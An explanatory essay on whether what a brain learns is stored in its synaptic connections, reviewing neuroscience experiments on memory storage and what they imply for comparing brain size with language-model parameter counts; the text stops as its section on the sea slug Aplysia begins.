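# Is everything a brain learns stored in its connectome? The evidence, and what it means for comparing brains with AI training

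## The claim and the arguments that rest on it

A connectome is a map of the connections between the neurons of a brain. The conventional view in neuroscience is that a person's memories, skills and habits are stored mainly in those connections, much as what a language model has learned is stored in the numbers adjusted during training. People arguing about artificial intelligence often assume this view when they compare a brain with a trained model and ask which is larger, which needs more experience, or how each acquires its values.

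The most familiar argument compares sizes. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make today's neural networks possible, made it in CBS News' *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023). The biggest chatbots of the time had about a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots knew far more than a person does. This suggested to him that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT 5* starts from nearly the same figures and ends with the question of how language models retain so many more facts if the brain has so much more room. In remarks that appear in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, said that the largest models have about as many parameters as a cat's brain has synapses. He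 asked why they were not as smart as a cat, and answered that something conceptually big is missing.

All three arguments count one connection in a brain against one number in a model. The hundredfold difference is meaningful only if four conditions hold. First, what a person learns has to be stored in the connections. If neurons also stored a lot of information in molecules inside the cell, a count of connections would miss much of the brain's storage. Second, one synapse has to be worth about one parameter, though a full description of a synapse might take several numbers (its strength, how fast it recovers, how it responds to different chemicals). Third, experience has to have set the connections being counted, since a connection permanently fixed by inheritance or chance holds nothing learned. Fourth, size has to affect performance in the same way in both systems. Steven Byrnes, a physicist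 turned AI safety researcher, doubts this last condition in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He thinks the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different in type from a deep neural network's, so he sees no reason to expect the same scaling laws, the regularities that relate a network's performance to its size and training data. If he is right, nobody knows how a hundredfold difference in size should affect performance.

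### Neurons, parameters and learning

A neuron is a brain cell that collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal through another fibre, the axon. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron influences another. Jain and Lichtman (2026) note in *From Pixels to Minds* that a single neuron often has thousands of partners, some far away. Synapses differ in strength, so the same signal may push one receiving neuron strongly towards firing and barely affect another. Estimates of the number of synapses in an adult brain range from 100 trillion, the figure Hinton used, to 1,000 trillion.

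In a language model, the counterpart of a synaptic strength is a parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion numbers that together encode what it has learned about language and the world, according to University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*. The numbers start out random. In training, the model predicts a piece of text, a procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Most of the numbers are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network acts on another. But daily.dev's *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what’s a parameter?* lists two other kinds: embeddings, which represent words, and biases, which adjust a unit's threshold. So even in an artificial network, some of what is learned is not a connection strength. The closest thing to a bias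 in a brain would be a learned property of a whole neuron, such as how easily it fires.

Neuroscientists call the brain's capacity for lasting change plasticity. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, last revised 2026) defines it as something in the brain changing durably, in a specific way and under specific conditions, because of a biochemical trigger. Often a synapse changes, but the change may also be in myelin (the insulating sheath around an axon) or gene expression (which genes a cell uses and how much).

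Some plasticity does not resemble training a model. Byrnes's example is a connection in the rat brain that strengthens whenever the rat wins a fight, making a frequent winner more aggressive. This connection is in effect a counter, one adjustable number in a circuit that the genome otherwise lays down. A learning algorithm that builds up knowledge adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, and works better with more of them. The chemistry at the synapse can be identical in both cases, so a biologist cannot tell which is happening just from seeing a synapse change.

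We also need to distinguish learning from growth and inheritance. For comparisons with AI, the useful test is whether a lasting change would have turned out differently if the individual had encountered or tried different things. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* quotes an estimate that a three-year-old has about a quadrillion synapses and an adult at most half as many. This is a large change in the connectome, but we can't tell from the count alone how much of it experience directed and how much would have happened in any child. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Center's *A new model for neural circuit formation* describes a model by Dániel Barabási, André Ferreira Castro and Florian Engert that separates three processes: development lays down the circuits for an animal's innate abilities, rare "Eureka" events update its knowledge quickly, and synapses are fine-tuned all the time.

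An animal can learn something without taking it from outside, however. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to judge good song but not knowing how to produce it, and that learns to sing by trial and error. Most people would call its species-typical song innate, but the bird learned the motor skill, which takes up storage like any other.

### What “connectome” means

The word "connectome" was ambiguous from the start. *The Human Connectome* (Sporns, Tononi and Kötter, 2005) proposed it for a dataset built around a table with a row and a column for every element of the brain. An entry is 1 if a connection exists, whatever its strength, and 0 if researchers have confirmed that there is none. Each existing connection also has entries for its strength, whether it excites or inhibits, and how long a signal takes to cross it. The word can mean either the table of ones and zeros or the table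 with all its annotations, and the paper supports both readings.

A connectome can also be mapped at different scales. Sporns and his co-authors thought a map of single neurons was infeasible for the near future and suggested starting with brain regions and the pathways between them. They wrote that wiring at that level varies relatively little within the species. A map that is much the same in everyone is unlikely to show what one person has learned, so the question only makes sense for maps that go down to single neurons and synapses.

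Jain and Lichtman, writing two decades later about maps that do resolve synapses, distinguish a "structural connectome", the graph of synaptic connections, from a "molecular connectome", which adds information about the genes and proteins at work in each cell. They list synaptic weights among the things missing from structure alone. Some plans for copying a brain into a computer need the molecular connectome. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses one in which microscopists would attach coloured tags to many receptors, the proteins through which a neuron detects chemical signals, and identifies tagging too few of them as the most likely reason the plan would fail.

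Two people can agree on every fact about the brain and still disagree about whether everything it learns is stored in its connectome, because they mean different things by the word. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, the comedian Jon Stewart supposed that a brain makes new connections when someone shows it something new, and Hinton corrected him, saying that it learns by changing the strengths of connections. If he is right, a person's knowledge lies in the connectome if the map includes strengths, but a map that records only which connections exist might look the same before and after a lesson. In one online debate about whether brains and deep learning share the same principles, a participant thought the word meant general wiring patterns. The same person readily agreed that the connectome changes through life after learning that it covers every connection in the brain.

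From here on, "connectome" means the map of which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and "bare wiring" means that map without the connection strengths.

### Three versions of the claim

With the word settled, "what we learn is in the connectome" can still mean three things.

- The strict claim: everything a person learns lies in connections and their strengths.
- The moderate claim: nearly everything does, and most comparisons can ignore the rest.
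- The recovery claim: a static map of the connectome is enough to recover what the person learned.

If learning adjusts the firing threshold of every neuron in the brain, the strict claim is false, but the moderate one can still hold. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so one learned number per neuron would add a thousandth to the count of learned numbers, and ten per neuron would add a hundredth. Neither is enough to matter in a comparison of sizes. An intracellular store, a memory of many bits written into molecules such as RNA inside the cell, could make the moderate claim false too, because it could hold more than the synapses do.

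Information stored outside the connectome may be small enough to ignore in a count but still matter to how a brain works. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that storage in the cell nucleus does not play the main role in human intelligence. But he rejects the idea that it never happens, or that its effect is so small that a simulation could leave it out and still behave like the original. His view is close to the moderate claim for the purpose of counting, but he disagrees with anyone who would build a copy of a brain from its connections alone.

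The recovery claim can fail even if the strict claim is true. For example, a language model's parameter file contains everything that training put into the model, but the file is only a very long list of numbers. Someone who had it could not run the model without a program specifying which numbers multiply which. Byrnes expects much the same problem with brains. A scan would yield "giant illegible databases of numbers", and researchers would have to work out separately what algorithms use them.

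Most of Byrnes's examples concern mammalian brains, but two come from small nervous systems whose wiring is already known. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its bare wiring has been public for decades. Yet as Byrnes understood the field in 2023 (he grants that he does not know the details), no model built up from its neurons reproduced all of its behaviour. He also quotes a history of neuroscience on a circuit of thirty-odd neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the lobster's stomach, which decades of recording and modelling have not fully explained. Both cases are evidence against the idea that a wiring diagram is enough to work out what a circuit does. They are much weaker evidence about where learning is stored, since most of what these circuits do is inherited.

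The recovery claim could also be true even if the strict one is false. If a learned change inside a neuron left a visible trace in its shape or synapses, researchers could infer the change from a good enough map. Jain and Lichtman report early successes in using AI to infer molecular features and cell types from electron microscope images, but cell types are largely inherited, and a setting that one animal learned would be harder to infer. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, sees promise in early studies that use connectome data to infer what individual neurons do. But those studies also drew on existing knowledge of the circuits, and in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* she leaves open whether the method extends to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.

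### Byrnes's rule of thumb

Byrnes holds that evolution gives the brain new features by adding new kinds of parts: types of neuron and synapse, and receptors for neuropeptides (small signalling molecules), each with its own peculiarities. Learning within a lifetime, in his view, adds new content by editing synapses.

The half about evolution rests on the size of the genome. Mice and humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes, which also have to build the rest of the body. A mutation that makes one type of neuron more active will often disturb two other types. Further mutations can repair the damage, but they have side effects of their own. Evolution can only reach a working design if the genome has more independently adjustable parts than the design has requirements. Byrnes therefore argues that the genome can hold recipes for perhaps a few thousand purpose-built types of neuron, not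 billions. Researchers who sequenced RNA from about four million cells across the mouse brain found cell types in the low thousands, which fits his estimate. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* cites a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, the regions that Byrnes takes to be mostly innate.

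Learning has no such limit. An algorithm that runs for a billion seconds, about 32 years, can produce billions of details that a full description of one adult would have to include.

Byrnes offers the rule as a starting point, with several reservations. He allows that some learned content may be stored through gene expression, though he guesses very little is. He would not call such storage a change in the type of neuron. A cell that keeps a learned number in its nucleus, and acts a little differently because of it, is still the same kind of cell with an adjustable setting. By contrast, the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum and the pyramidal cells of the cortex look different, behave differently and do different jobs, and the genome has to use some of its limited capacity to specify each. Without this distinction, every neuron with its own learned setting would count as a new type, and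 learning would seem to create neuron types, which the rule reserves for evolution.

A critic objected that 20,000 genes could combine into an almost unlimited number of cell types. Byrnes agreed that thirty genetic switches, each randomly on or off, would yield about a billion types, but anyone trying to understand such a brain would only need to work out what the thirty switches do. Another participant pointed out a similar case in biology. Vertebrate neurons express varying combinations of proteins called protocadherins, which seems to help each neuron distinguish itself from others. Byrnes also conceded that the gene count is only a sanity check, and that he could not confidently rule out tens of thousands of types on that basis alone.

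The rat's fight counter qualifies the other half, because it is also an edit to a synapse but stores just a running total. So even if all learned content is in synapses, not every change in a synapse is the kind of knowledge that a model's weights hold.

Only the half about learning matters to the question of storage, and it does not depend on the genome argument. The mouse could have a hundred thousand types of neuron and still store what it learns in its synapses. The half about evolution helps with a separate task, distinguishing inherited structure from learned content. The size of the genome and the number of cell types don't show where a memory is stored, so that evidence has to come from experiments on animals that have learned something.

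### The order of the checks

An argument from human learning to AI is easiest to test in the following order, because failing an early step can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Does the argument depend on where learning resides? A comparison between the number of words a child hears and the number in a model's training text does not. It would stand even if every memory turned out to be a molecule.
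2. Which version of the claim does it need? The size comparison needs the moderate claim, with strengths included. A plan to copy a person from a brain scan needs the recovery claim.
3. How good is the evidence that synapses hold what an animal has learned, and how good is the evidence for stores elsewhere? A size comparison can shrug off a few numbers per neuron but not an archive inside each one.
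4. Does the figure in the argument refer to storage capacity, the most information a system's physical states could hold, or to stored content, the information a person has in fact retained? Hinton's 100 trillion connections are a rough measure of capacity. His remark that the chatbot knows more is about content.
5. How much of the structure did experience set? Whatever inheritance or chance put there has to come out of the total before anyone compares it with a model's trained parameters.
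6. Does the conclusion follow once the quantities are right? Two systems can both store what they learn in connections and still learn by different rules and from different signals. Hinton and LeCun made the same equation of synapses with parameters, and it did not settle which of them was right about the machines.

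## Evidence that learning is stored in synapses

Many things in an animal change when it learns, and most of them hold no memory. To show that synapses store memories, experimenters need three results. The synapses must change when the animal learns and stay changed for as long as it remembers. Reversing the change must remove the memory. And making the change artificially must give the animal a memory of something it never experienced.

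A synaptic change that accompanies learning might only be a side effect. Removing a memory by disrupting synapses is better evidence, but behaviour would look the same if the disruption only stopped the memory from affecting it. Creating a memory by altering synapses is the hardest result to explain away, because the animal never had the experience that would normally have produced the memory.

### How a synapse becomes stronger or weaker

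In the mammalian cortex, most synapses that excite the receiving neuron sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions from its dendrites. When a signal arrives, the axon releases the chemical glutamate, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the spine. AMPA receptors open straight away and let in charged particles, which push the neuron towards firing. The more AMPA receptors a spine has, the stronger the synapse. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but a magnesium ion blocks them until other input has strongly activated the neuron, so they pass current only when the sending and receiving neurons are active at about the same time.

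Open NMDA receptors let in calcium. After a burst of rapid signals, a lot of calcium enters at once and activates enzymes such as CaMKII, which make the neuron add AMPA receptors to the synapse. The next signal then produces a larger response, and the spine grows. If the increase lasts for hours or longer, neuroscientists call it long-term potentiation (LTP). In long-term depression (LTD), slow, repeated signals let in less calcium at a time, which activates other enzymes. The neuron then withdraws AMPA receptors, the response weakens and the spine shrinks.

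Both changes can be specific to one pathway, so a neuron can strengthen the synapses that were active and leave the rest unchanged. They also visibly alter the synapse. According to *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*, the size of a spine's head correlates strongly with the current through its AMPA receptors. Someone mapping a connectome can therefore estimate a synapse's strength from the size of its spine head.

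The standard laboratory example is fear conditioning, in which an animal hears a tone, gets a shock to the foot and afterwards fears the tone. The shock strongly activates neurons in the amygdala, a region that fear learning depends on. According to *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction*, the tone alone activates these neurons only weakly, but their response to it strengthens because the tone coincides with the shock.

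Other kinds of learning also change synapses. *Cortical Synaptic AMPA Receptor Plasticity During Motor Learning* (Roth, Cudmore and colleagues, 2019) tracked AMPA receptors in the cortex of living mice as the mice learned to reach with a forelimb. Daily training raised receptor levels at a subset of spines that lay close together. Learning can also involve weakening synapses. *Optogenetic Control of Synaptic AMPA Receptor Endocytosis Reveals Roles of LTD* (2018) used light to control the withdrawal of AMPA receptors from synapses in living animals, and linked this weakening, called long-term depression (LTD), to motor learning.

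### Switching a fear memory off and on

Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, removed and restored a memory by changing one pathway in the rat brain. They used optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive channel so that a flash makes them fire. They put the channel into neurons in two auditory regions and aimed an optical fibre at the amygdala, where their axons end. Flashes there replaced a tone.

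The rats had already learned to press a lever for a reward, and a frightened rat presses less. Flashes alone had no effect on pressing. After the researchers paired the flashes with shocks, the flashes made the rats press much less, but giving flashes and shocks at separate times did not have this effect. Pairing also changed the synapses. The ratio of current through AMPA receptors to current through NMDA receptors, which rises with LTP, averaged 4.4 in rats that had received the pairing, 2.1 in those that had received flashes and shocks separately, and 2.4 in untrained rats.

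They then tried to undo the change in 12 trained rats with 900 flashes, one per second, to induce LTD. The next day the rats no longer reacted to the light. Five bursts of 100 flashes, at 100 per second, induced LTP, and a day later the fear was back. They repeated both steps in the same rats and got the same results.

To check whether strengthening this pathway would frighten any rat, the researchers gave the rapid bursts to rats that had never experienced the light together with a shock. Those rats showed no fear, so the bursts had been restoring something in the earlier rats. But this also means that strengthening the pathway was not enough to create a memory, so the experiment did not produce the third result.

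The control also shows that some trace of the lesson survived the slow flashes. Untrained rats and rats whose memory had been switched off behaved alike, yet the bursts produced fear only in those that had once learned it. The trace may have been in the same synapses. In separate recordings from anaesthetised rats, the slow flashes reduced the pathway's response only to about 82% of its starting level, so they may have left differences between individual synapses intact. Nabavi and colleagues suggest that fear may require strengthening a particular subset of inputs, and that pairing probably makes further changes that the bursts alone do not. Someone who thinks that memories lie inside neurons could also point to this trace.

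Another experiment reproduced the main effect. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports that inducing LTD a day after training reduced mice's fear of a tone for up to 14 days without changing their fear of the training box. Inducing LTP afterwards restored their fear of the tone.

### Shrinking the spines that learning enlarged

An optical fibre aimed at a pathway affects all its light-sensitive axons, whether or not they took part in the learning. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues targeted only recently strengthened synapses, using a protein they designed to gather at spines that have just grown or enlarged and shrink them under light.

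After mice learned to balance on a rotating rod, more spines in their motor cortex had grown or enlarged than in untrained mice. The labelled spines were in only 10–20% of neurons, with about 100 in each, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*. When the researchers shrank these spines with light, the mice lost the skill. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* notes that the mice could still perform a different task they had learned earlier. General damage to the motor cortex is therefore an unlikely explanation for the loss.

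*The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light impaired the skill when applied immediately after training or one day later, but not two days later. Hayashi-Takagi and her colleagues said this was because, by the second day, the label marked spines that had strengthened spontaneously, not those that training had changed. The timing alone could also mean that the memory had come to depend on other synapses. The researchers could not restore the memory as Nabavi's group had, because shrinking a spine this way is irreversible.

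### Creating a fear that the animal never learned

In *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient*, Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025) looked for all three results in one study. An engram is the lasting physical trace of a memory, and engram cells are the neurons thought to carry it. Researchers usually find these cells through genes that neurons switch on shortly after intense activity. The team gave mice shocks in a particular box and labelled the amygdala neurons that had been active.

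The ratio of AMPA to NMDA current rose only in the labelled neurons and was still high a week later. In mice that had first spent a night in the box, and so did not learn to fear it, a similar number of neurons became labelled but the ratio did not rise. The increase was therefore associated with learning, not just with activity.

To reverse it, the researchers used a virus to give the labelled cells a mutant form of CaMKII that weakens synapses. The protein takes days to build up, so the mice still remembered the box a few hours after training. A week later their memory was much poorer, and it was still poor at four weeks. There was no such loss in mice that received normal CaMKII or in mice whose mutant protein went into neurons that had been active in a different box.

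For the creation test, mice visited a new box on one day and received a shock in a different place on another day. The researchers gave a light-sensitive channel to the neurons active on each occasion, including neurons elsewhere in the brain that send signals to the amygdala. They then stimulated the amygdala with 100 flashes of light per second. Afterwards the mice froze in the new box, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third box. This worked only if the neurons from both occasions had the channel. Slow flashes removed the artificial fear.

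Light can have effects elsewhere in a circuit, so the researchers also tried a chemical method. They put a form of CaMKII that strengthens synapses into the amygdala neurons that had responded to the shock. This also produced fear, but it is harder to call it a memory of a place, because the mice feared the tone and several boxes, including one that the experimenters had not linked to any labelled neurons.

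The light experiment is still the best evidence that changing synapses can create a specific association. But the researchers did not have to work out which neurons represent the box, because the mouse's visit to the box selected them. They linked two things that the brain already represented. None of these experiments wrote a detailed memory, such as a face or a route, into synapses from scratch.

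The two fear studies also led to different conclusions about what happens when an animal learns that a danger has passed. If a rat hears the tone many times without a shock, its fear fades, which is called extinction. Nabavi and colleagues could not restore an extinguished fear with LTP, and concluded that extinction was not a weakening of the synapses that training had strengthened. But when Cardozo and colleagues extinguished a fear of a box, the strengthened synapses weakened, and retraining strengthened them again. They suggest that extinction combines unlearning with new learning, which could happen elsewhere in the circuit.

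### What changed in a reconstructed engram

*Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mapped synapses, whereas all the experiments above measured or manipulated them without mapping them. The researchers studied the pathway from area CA3 to area CA1 of the hippocampus, a region that many new memories depend on. They gave mice shocks in an unfamiliar box and labelled neurons active around that time with an enzyme visible under an electron microscope. A week later, they imaged blocks of tissue about a twentieth of a millimetre across, each with some 200,000 synapses, and traced the connections with the help of AI.

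According to the textbook theory, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, neurons that fire together strengthen their connections with one another. If so, the neurons in an engram should have unusually many or unusually strong connections among themselves. Uytiepo and colleagues found no strong preference for such connections. Labelled CA3 neurons did not connect preferentially to labelled CA1 neurons. Labelled and unlabelled neurons also had almost the same number of spines and axon terminals.

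Labelled CA3 axons had more multisynaptic boutons, which are terminals that contact several spines at once, and these boutons were more complex. This happened whether or not the receiving neurons had also been active, but only in mice that received shocks, not in mice that just explored the box. Some individual synapses had grown, but only in restricted places, and electrical recordings showed no widespread change in synaptic strength. The labelled CA1 neurons also needed stronger stimulation to fire, a change that a map of connections would not show.

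Earlier work had supported the textbook picture. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* describes a study that used fluorescent tags to mark synapses between the same two areas. After fear conditioning, synapses were larger and denser where engram cells in CA3 connected to engram cells in CA1. The two studies may disagree partly because of labelling. In the reconstruction study, about 9% of neurons were labelled after training, but so were about 2.5% in mice given the labelling drug without training. If a similar share of neurons in the trained mice were labelled for reasons unrelated to the memory, they would dilute any preference among the other labelled cells, though they would be unlikely to hide a strong one.

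The finding about multisynaptic boutons needs confirmation as well. NIH, the US government medical research agency that helped fund the study, noted that the boutons' precise role in memory still needed investigation. Later that year, Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported fewer complex boutons in CA1 after the same type of training, in *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*. The same group had already found evidence that the synaptic basis of a fear memory changes with age, with LTP supporting it in young mice but not in old ones.

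These disputes barely weaken the view that nearly all learning is in the connectome, because most of the candidate mechanisms are changes in which neurons connect or how strongly. They are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to recover a memory from a static map. If a memory formed a tight cluster of strong connections, researchers would at least know where to look. If it didn't, they would need another way to tell which of 200,000 synapses in a tiny piece of tissue belong to that memory.

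### Memories that survive a silenced brain

Long-term memories can survive a stop in the brain's electrical activity. In some operations, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation of blood, a procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. The brain's electrical activity ceases, yet *Structural brain preservation* notes that patients recover without major effects on their long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold have also kept their memories. Signals circulating through a loop of neurons would have been lost when activity stopped, so these memories must have depended on something that stays in place without it.

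In one experiment, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers froze and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes this result but cautions that one of the paper's authors conducted the experiment and that nobody has independently replicated it. The result is also weak evidence about human brains because a worm's nervous system is tiny.

Showing that the store is static does not show that it consists of synapses, because molecules inside a neuron could also survive a period of electrical silence. The spines of mature hippocampal neurons disappear at low temperatures and reappear in the same places on rewarming, which *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites as a reason for caution. If that happens in patients during deep cooling, something else must preserve the spines' locations, so the spines cannot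 be the only record of what the patients know.

### How a memory could outlast its molecules

The proteins in a synapse break down, and the neuron replaces them within days, weeks or at most months, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (2025). Yet some memories last for decades. It is hard to see how a synapse could stay strong for that long if its strength depends on molecules that soon disappear.

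Francis Crick suggested in 1984 that an interaction between proteins could outlast the individual molecules, as long as new ones joined before all the old ones had gone. In *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) reported two proteins that seem to work this way. PKMζ is an enzyme that strengthens synapses and, unlike most related enzymes, is always active. It cannot stay at the right synapses by itself, but is held there by KIBRA, a protein whose variants are associated with differences in people's memory performance.

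The researchers strengthened one pathway in slices of mouse hippocampus. Three hours later they added a drug, ζ-stat, that stops the two proteins from binding. Over the next four hours the strengthening disappeared, while a second, unstrengthened pathway in the same slice did not change. The strengthening did not return after the researchers washed the drug out. So the bond seems to maintain the change rather than just pass on the effect of something more permanent.

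They then trained mice to avoid one sector of a slowly rotating arena and injected ζ-stat into the hippocampus the next day. Two days after the injection, the mice had forgotten which sector to avoid. The drug had no such effect on mice without PKMζ, which is good evidence that it works through this enzyme. But those mice could still learn and remember because related enzymes compensate, so PKMζ is just one way of maintaining a memory.

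Hsieh, Cano and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, ran the test on older memories in *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory*. Individual PKMζ and KIBRA molecules are estimated to last a few days, but the drug still abolished a four-week-old memory. There were only five mice in each group. The paper also proposes how the bond outlasts the molecules that form it. A single pair would eventually separate and its two molecules would break down, but in a cluster of three or more pairs, the surviving members could act as a template that captures replacements. This proposal is less certain because the study did not observe clusters directly. The evidence for them comes from a mathematical model and from structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, an AI system for modelling proteins.

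*Generating models for isoform-specific PKM-KIBRA interactions with BIFC, stabilization and AlphaFold 3* (Amoah, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) shares one author with the 2024 study. Its team has investigated long-term changes in the synapses of the sea slug *Aplysia*, and also proposes that persistently active enzymes maintain the strength of specialised synapses. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* reviews mouse experiments in which removing KIBRA or producing too much of it impaired memory. It adds that the protein may matter in other cells, such as astrocytes, which support neurons.

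This applies only to synapses that stay in place while their proteins change, but spines also come and go. Experience makes neurons grow new spines, and Uytiepo and colleagues note that the loss of others seems to balance the growth. KIBRA and PKMζ cannot preserve the strength of a synapse that no longer exists. The memory might depend on the spines that persist, or be spread over so many that losing some does little damage. A brain might also gradually move a memory to new synapses, in which case the memory would still be in the connectome, but a map made before the move would no longer show where.

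### What 312 neuroscientists said

In 2016 a group of prominent memory researchers wrote that there was a clear consensus that memories are located in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested for this consensus with a survey in 2024. They received responses from 33 people who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 who had presented at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

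On one question, 70.5% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the structural basis of long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". That statement is close to the moderate claim. The 70.5% is a clear majority, but it falls well short of the consensus that the 2016 paper described.

On another question, only 45.6% of respondents agreed that scientists could, in theory, read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, and 32.1% disagreed. That snapshot included the state of individual biomolecules, which is much more detail than a connectome contains.

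The survey's best-known figure, about 40%, comes from a third question, about a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a method that fixes tissue chemically and then stores it in the cold. Assuming the procedure had worked perfectly, participants estimated the probability that the brain would still contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but few participants may have held a view close to that, as the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Participants also estimated the probability that a working digital copy with the original's memories could be built from such a brain. The median was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists could also record the activity of the animal's brain cells.

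Someone can give the majority answer to the first question and a low probability to the third without contradiction, because knowing where memories are stored does not mean being able to read them. When asked what would be needed besides a snapshot to read memories, participants most often chose recordings of changing neural activity (46.5%). The 41% does not measure confidence in reading memories from a connectome alone, because a perfectly preserved brain also keeps proteins and other molecules.

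A survey can show how opinion is divided but not which opinion is right. Only 12% of the invited memory specialists and 7% of the invited conference group responded, and they may not be typical. The first question began by telling participants that some neuroscientists hold the synaptic view, which may have encouraged agreement. Several people who agreed commented that the matter could go either way or that their answer was speculation.

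The survey also found no agreement about which features of a synapse matter. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare the situation with genetics, where biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists have no equivalent rule for memory. Most expect to find one at the synapse, but they do not know whether it involves the receptors on particular spines, the overall strength of connections between groups of neurons, or several features together.

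## Evidence that memories are stored inside neurons

Neuroscientists who think memories are stored inside neurons accept that synapses change when an animal learns, but they hold that molecules in the cell store the memory and that synapses only let it affect behaviour. Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, argues that the light experiments by Nabavi's and Hayashi-Takagi's groups cannot rule out this view.

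To support this view, an experiment has to separate the memory from the synaptic change. The amount of information it locates inside the cell also matters, because the moderate claim is compatible with each neuron learning a delay or a threshold, but not with every neuron storing many thousands of bits.

### A cell that learns a delay

If a tone regularly comes a fraction of a second before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the puff. The timing depends on Purkinje cells in the cerebellum, whose constant firing holds back the blink. After training, they pause at the right moment, and the animal blinks. Parallel fibres, the axons of small neurons called granule cells, carry signals such as the tone to the Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives input from roughly 200,000 of these fibres, according to *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar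 Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning*. A separate input, the climbing fibre, signals the puff.

In the standard account, synapses store the delay. The tone starts a changing pattern of activity among the granule cells, so which cells are active depends on how much time has passed, as *Perceiving the passage of time* explains. Synapses that were active just before the climbing fibre fired become weaker. The next time the tone sounds, the Purkinje cell receives less excitation at that point in the delay and pauses.

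In 2014, Fredrik Johansson and colleagues removed the changing pattern in experiments on decerebrate ferrets, in which the higher brain no longer controls the rest. They stimulated parallel fibres directly, once every 10 milliseconds, for 200 to 800 milliseconds before stimulating the climbing fibre. Because the same fibres were active throughout, weakening their synapses would have reduced the Purkinje cell's excitation evenly rather than at a particular moment. The cells still learned to pause at the right time.

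*Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that the pause was deepest about 75 milliseconds before the climbing-fibre signal was due, whichever delay the researchers had used. Nearby inhibitory neurons also receive input from parallel fibres and might have shaped the response, but the timing persisted when the researchers blocked those neurons. Blocking mGluR7, a glutamate receptor, did disrupt it. In 2017 Dan-Anders Jirenhed and colleagues reported that Purkinje cells can learn more than one delay. This extends the finding but is not an independent replication, because Jirenhed also co-authored the 2014 paper.

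The memory could instead be stored in the synapses. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which the biochemistry of each synapse on the Purkinje cell stores the delay. If the model is right, a map of connection strengths would still miss the memory, because each synapse would hold a learned time as well as a learned strength. The strict claim would then be false, and describing one synapse would take more than one parameter.

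Artificial stimulation may also make a cell do something it does not normally need to do, but Gershman gives several reasons to doubt that the standard account describes the intact animal either. Blocking the weakening of these synapses has little effect on the timing of blinks. The weakening appears within minutes, while the learned pause takes hours. When researchers stimulate the inputs to granule cells, the cells tend to respond quickly and much alike, but a clock made of granule cells would require them to respond at different times.

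This is the best evidence that something other than a connection strength can hold learned information in a vertebrate. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* goes further and treats the Purkinje cell as where the brain stores the duration, as information measurable in bits. But choosing among delays from 200 to 800 milliseconds in steps of 10 takes only about six bits. Even if every Purkinje cell stored several delays, the total would be a tiny fraction of what its 200,000 inputs could hold. The total would be larger if each synapse stored its own delay, as in Mandwal's model, but then the information would not be stored in the cell body.

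### A memory that returns after its synapses have gone

The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its siphon when something touches it. After a series of electric shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon in for much longer, a change called sensitization. The shocks release serotonin, which strengthens the synapses between the sensory and motor neurons that control the reflex. Researchers can reproduce this strengthening in a dish with just one sensory neuron and one motor neuron.

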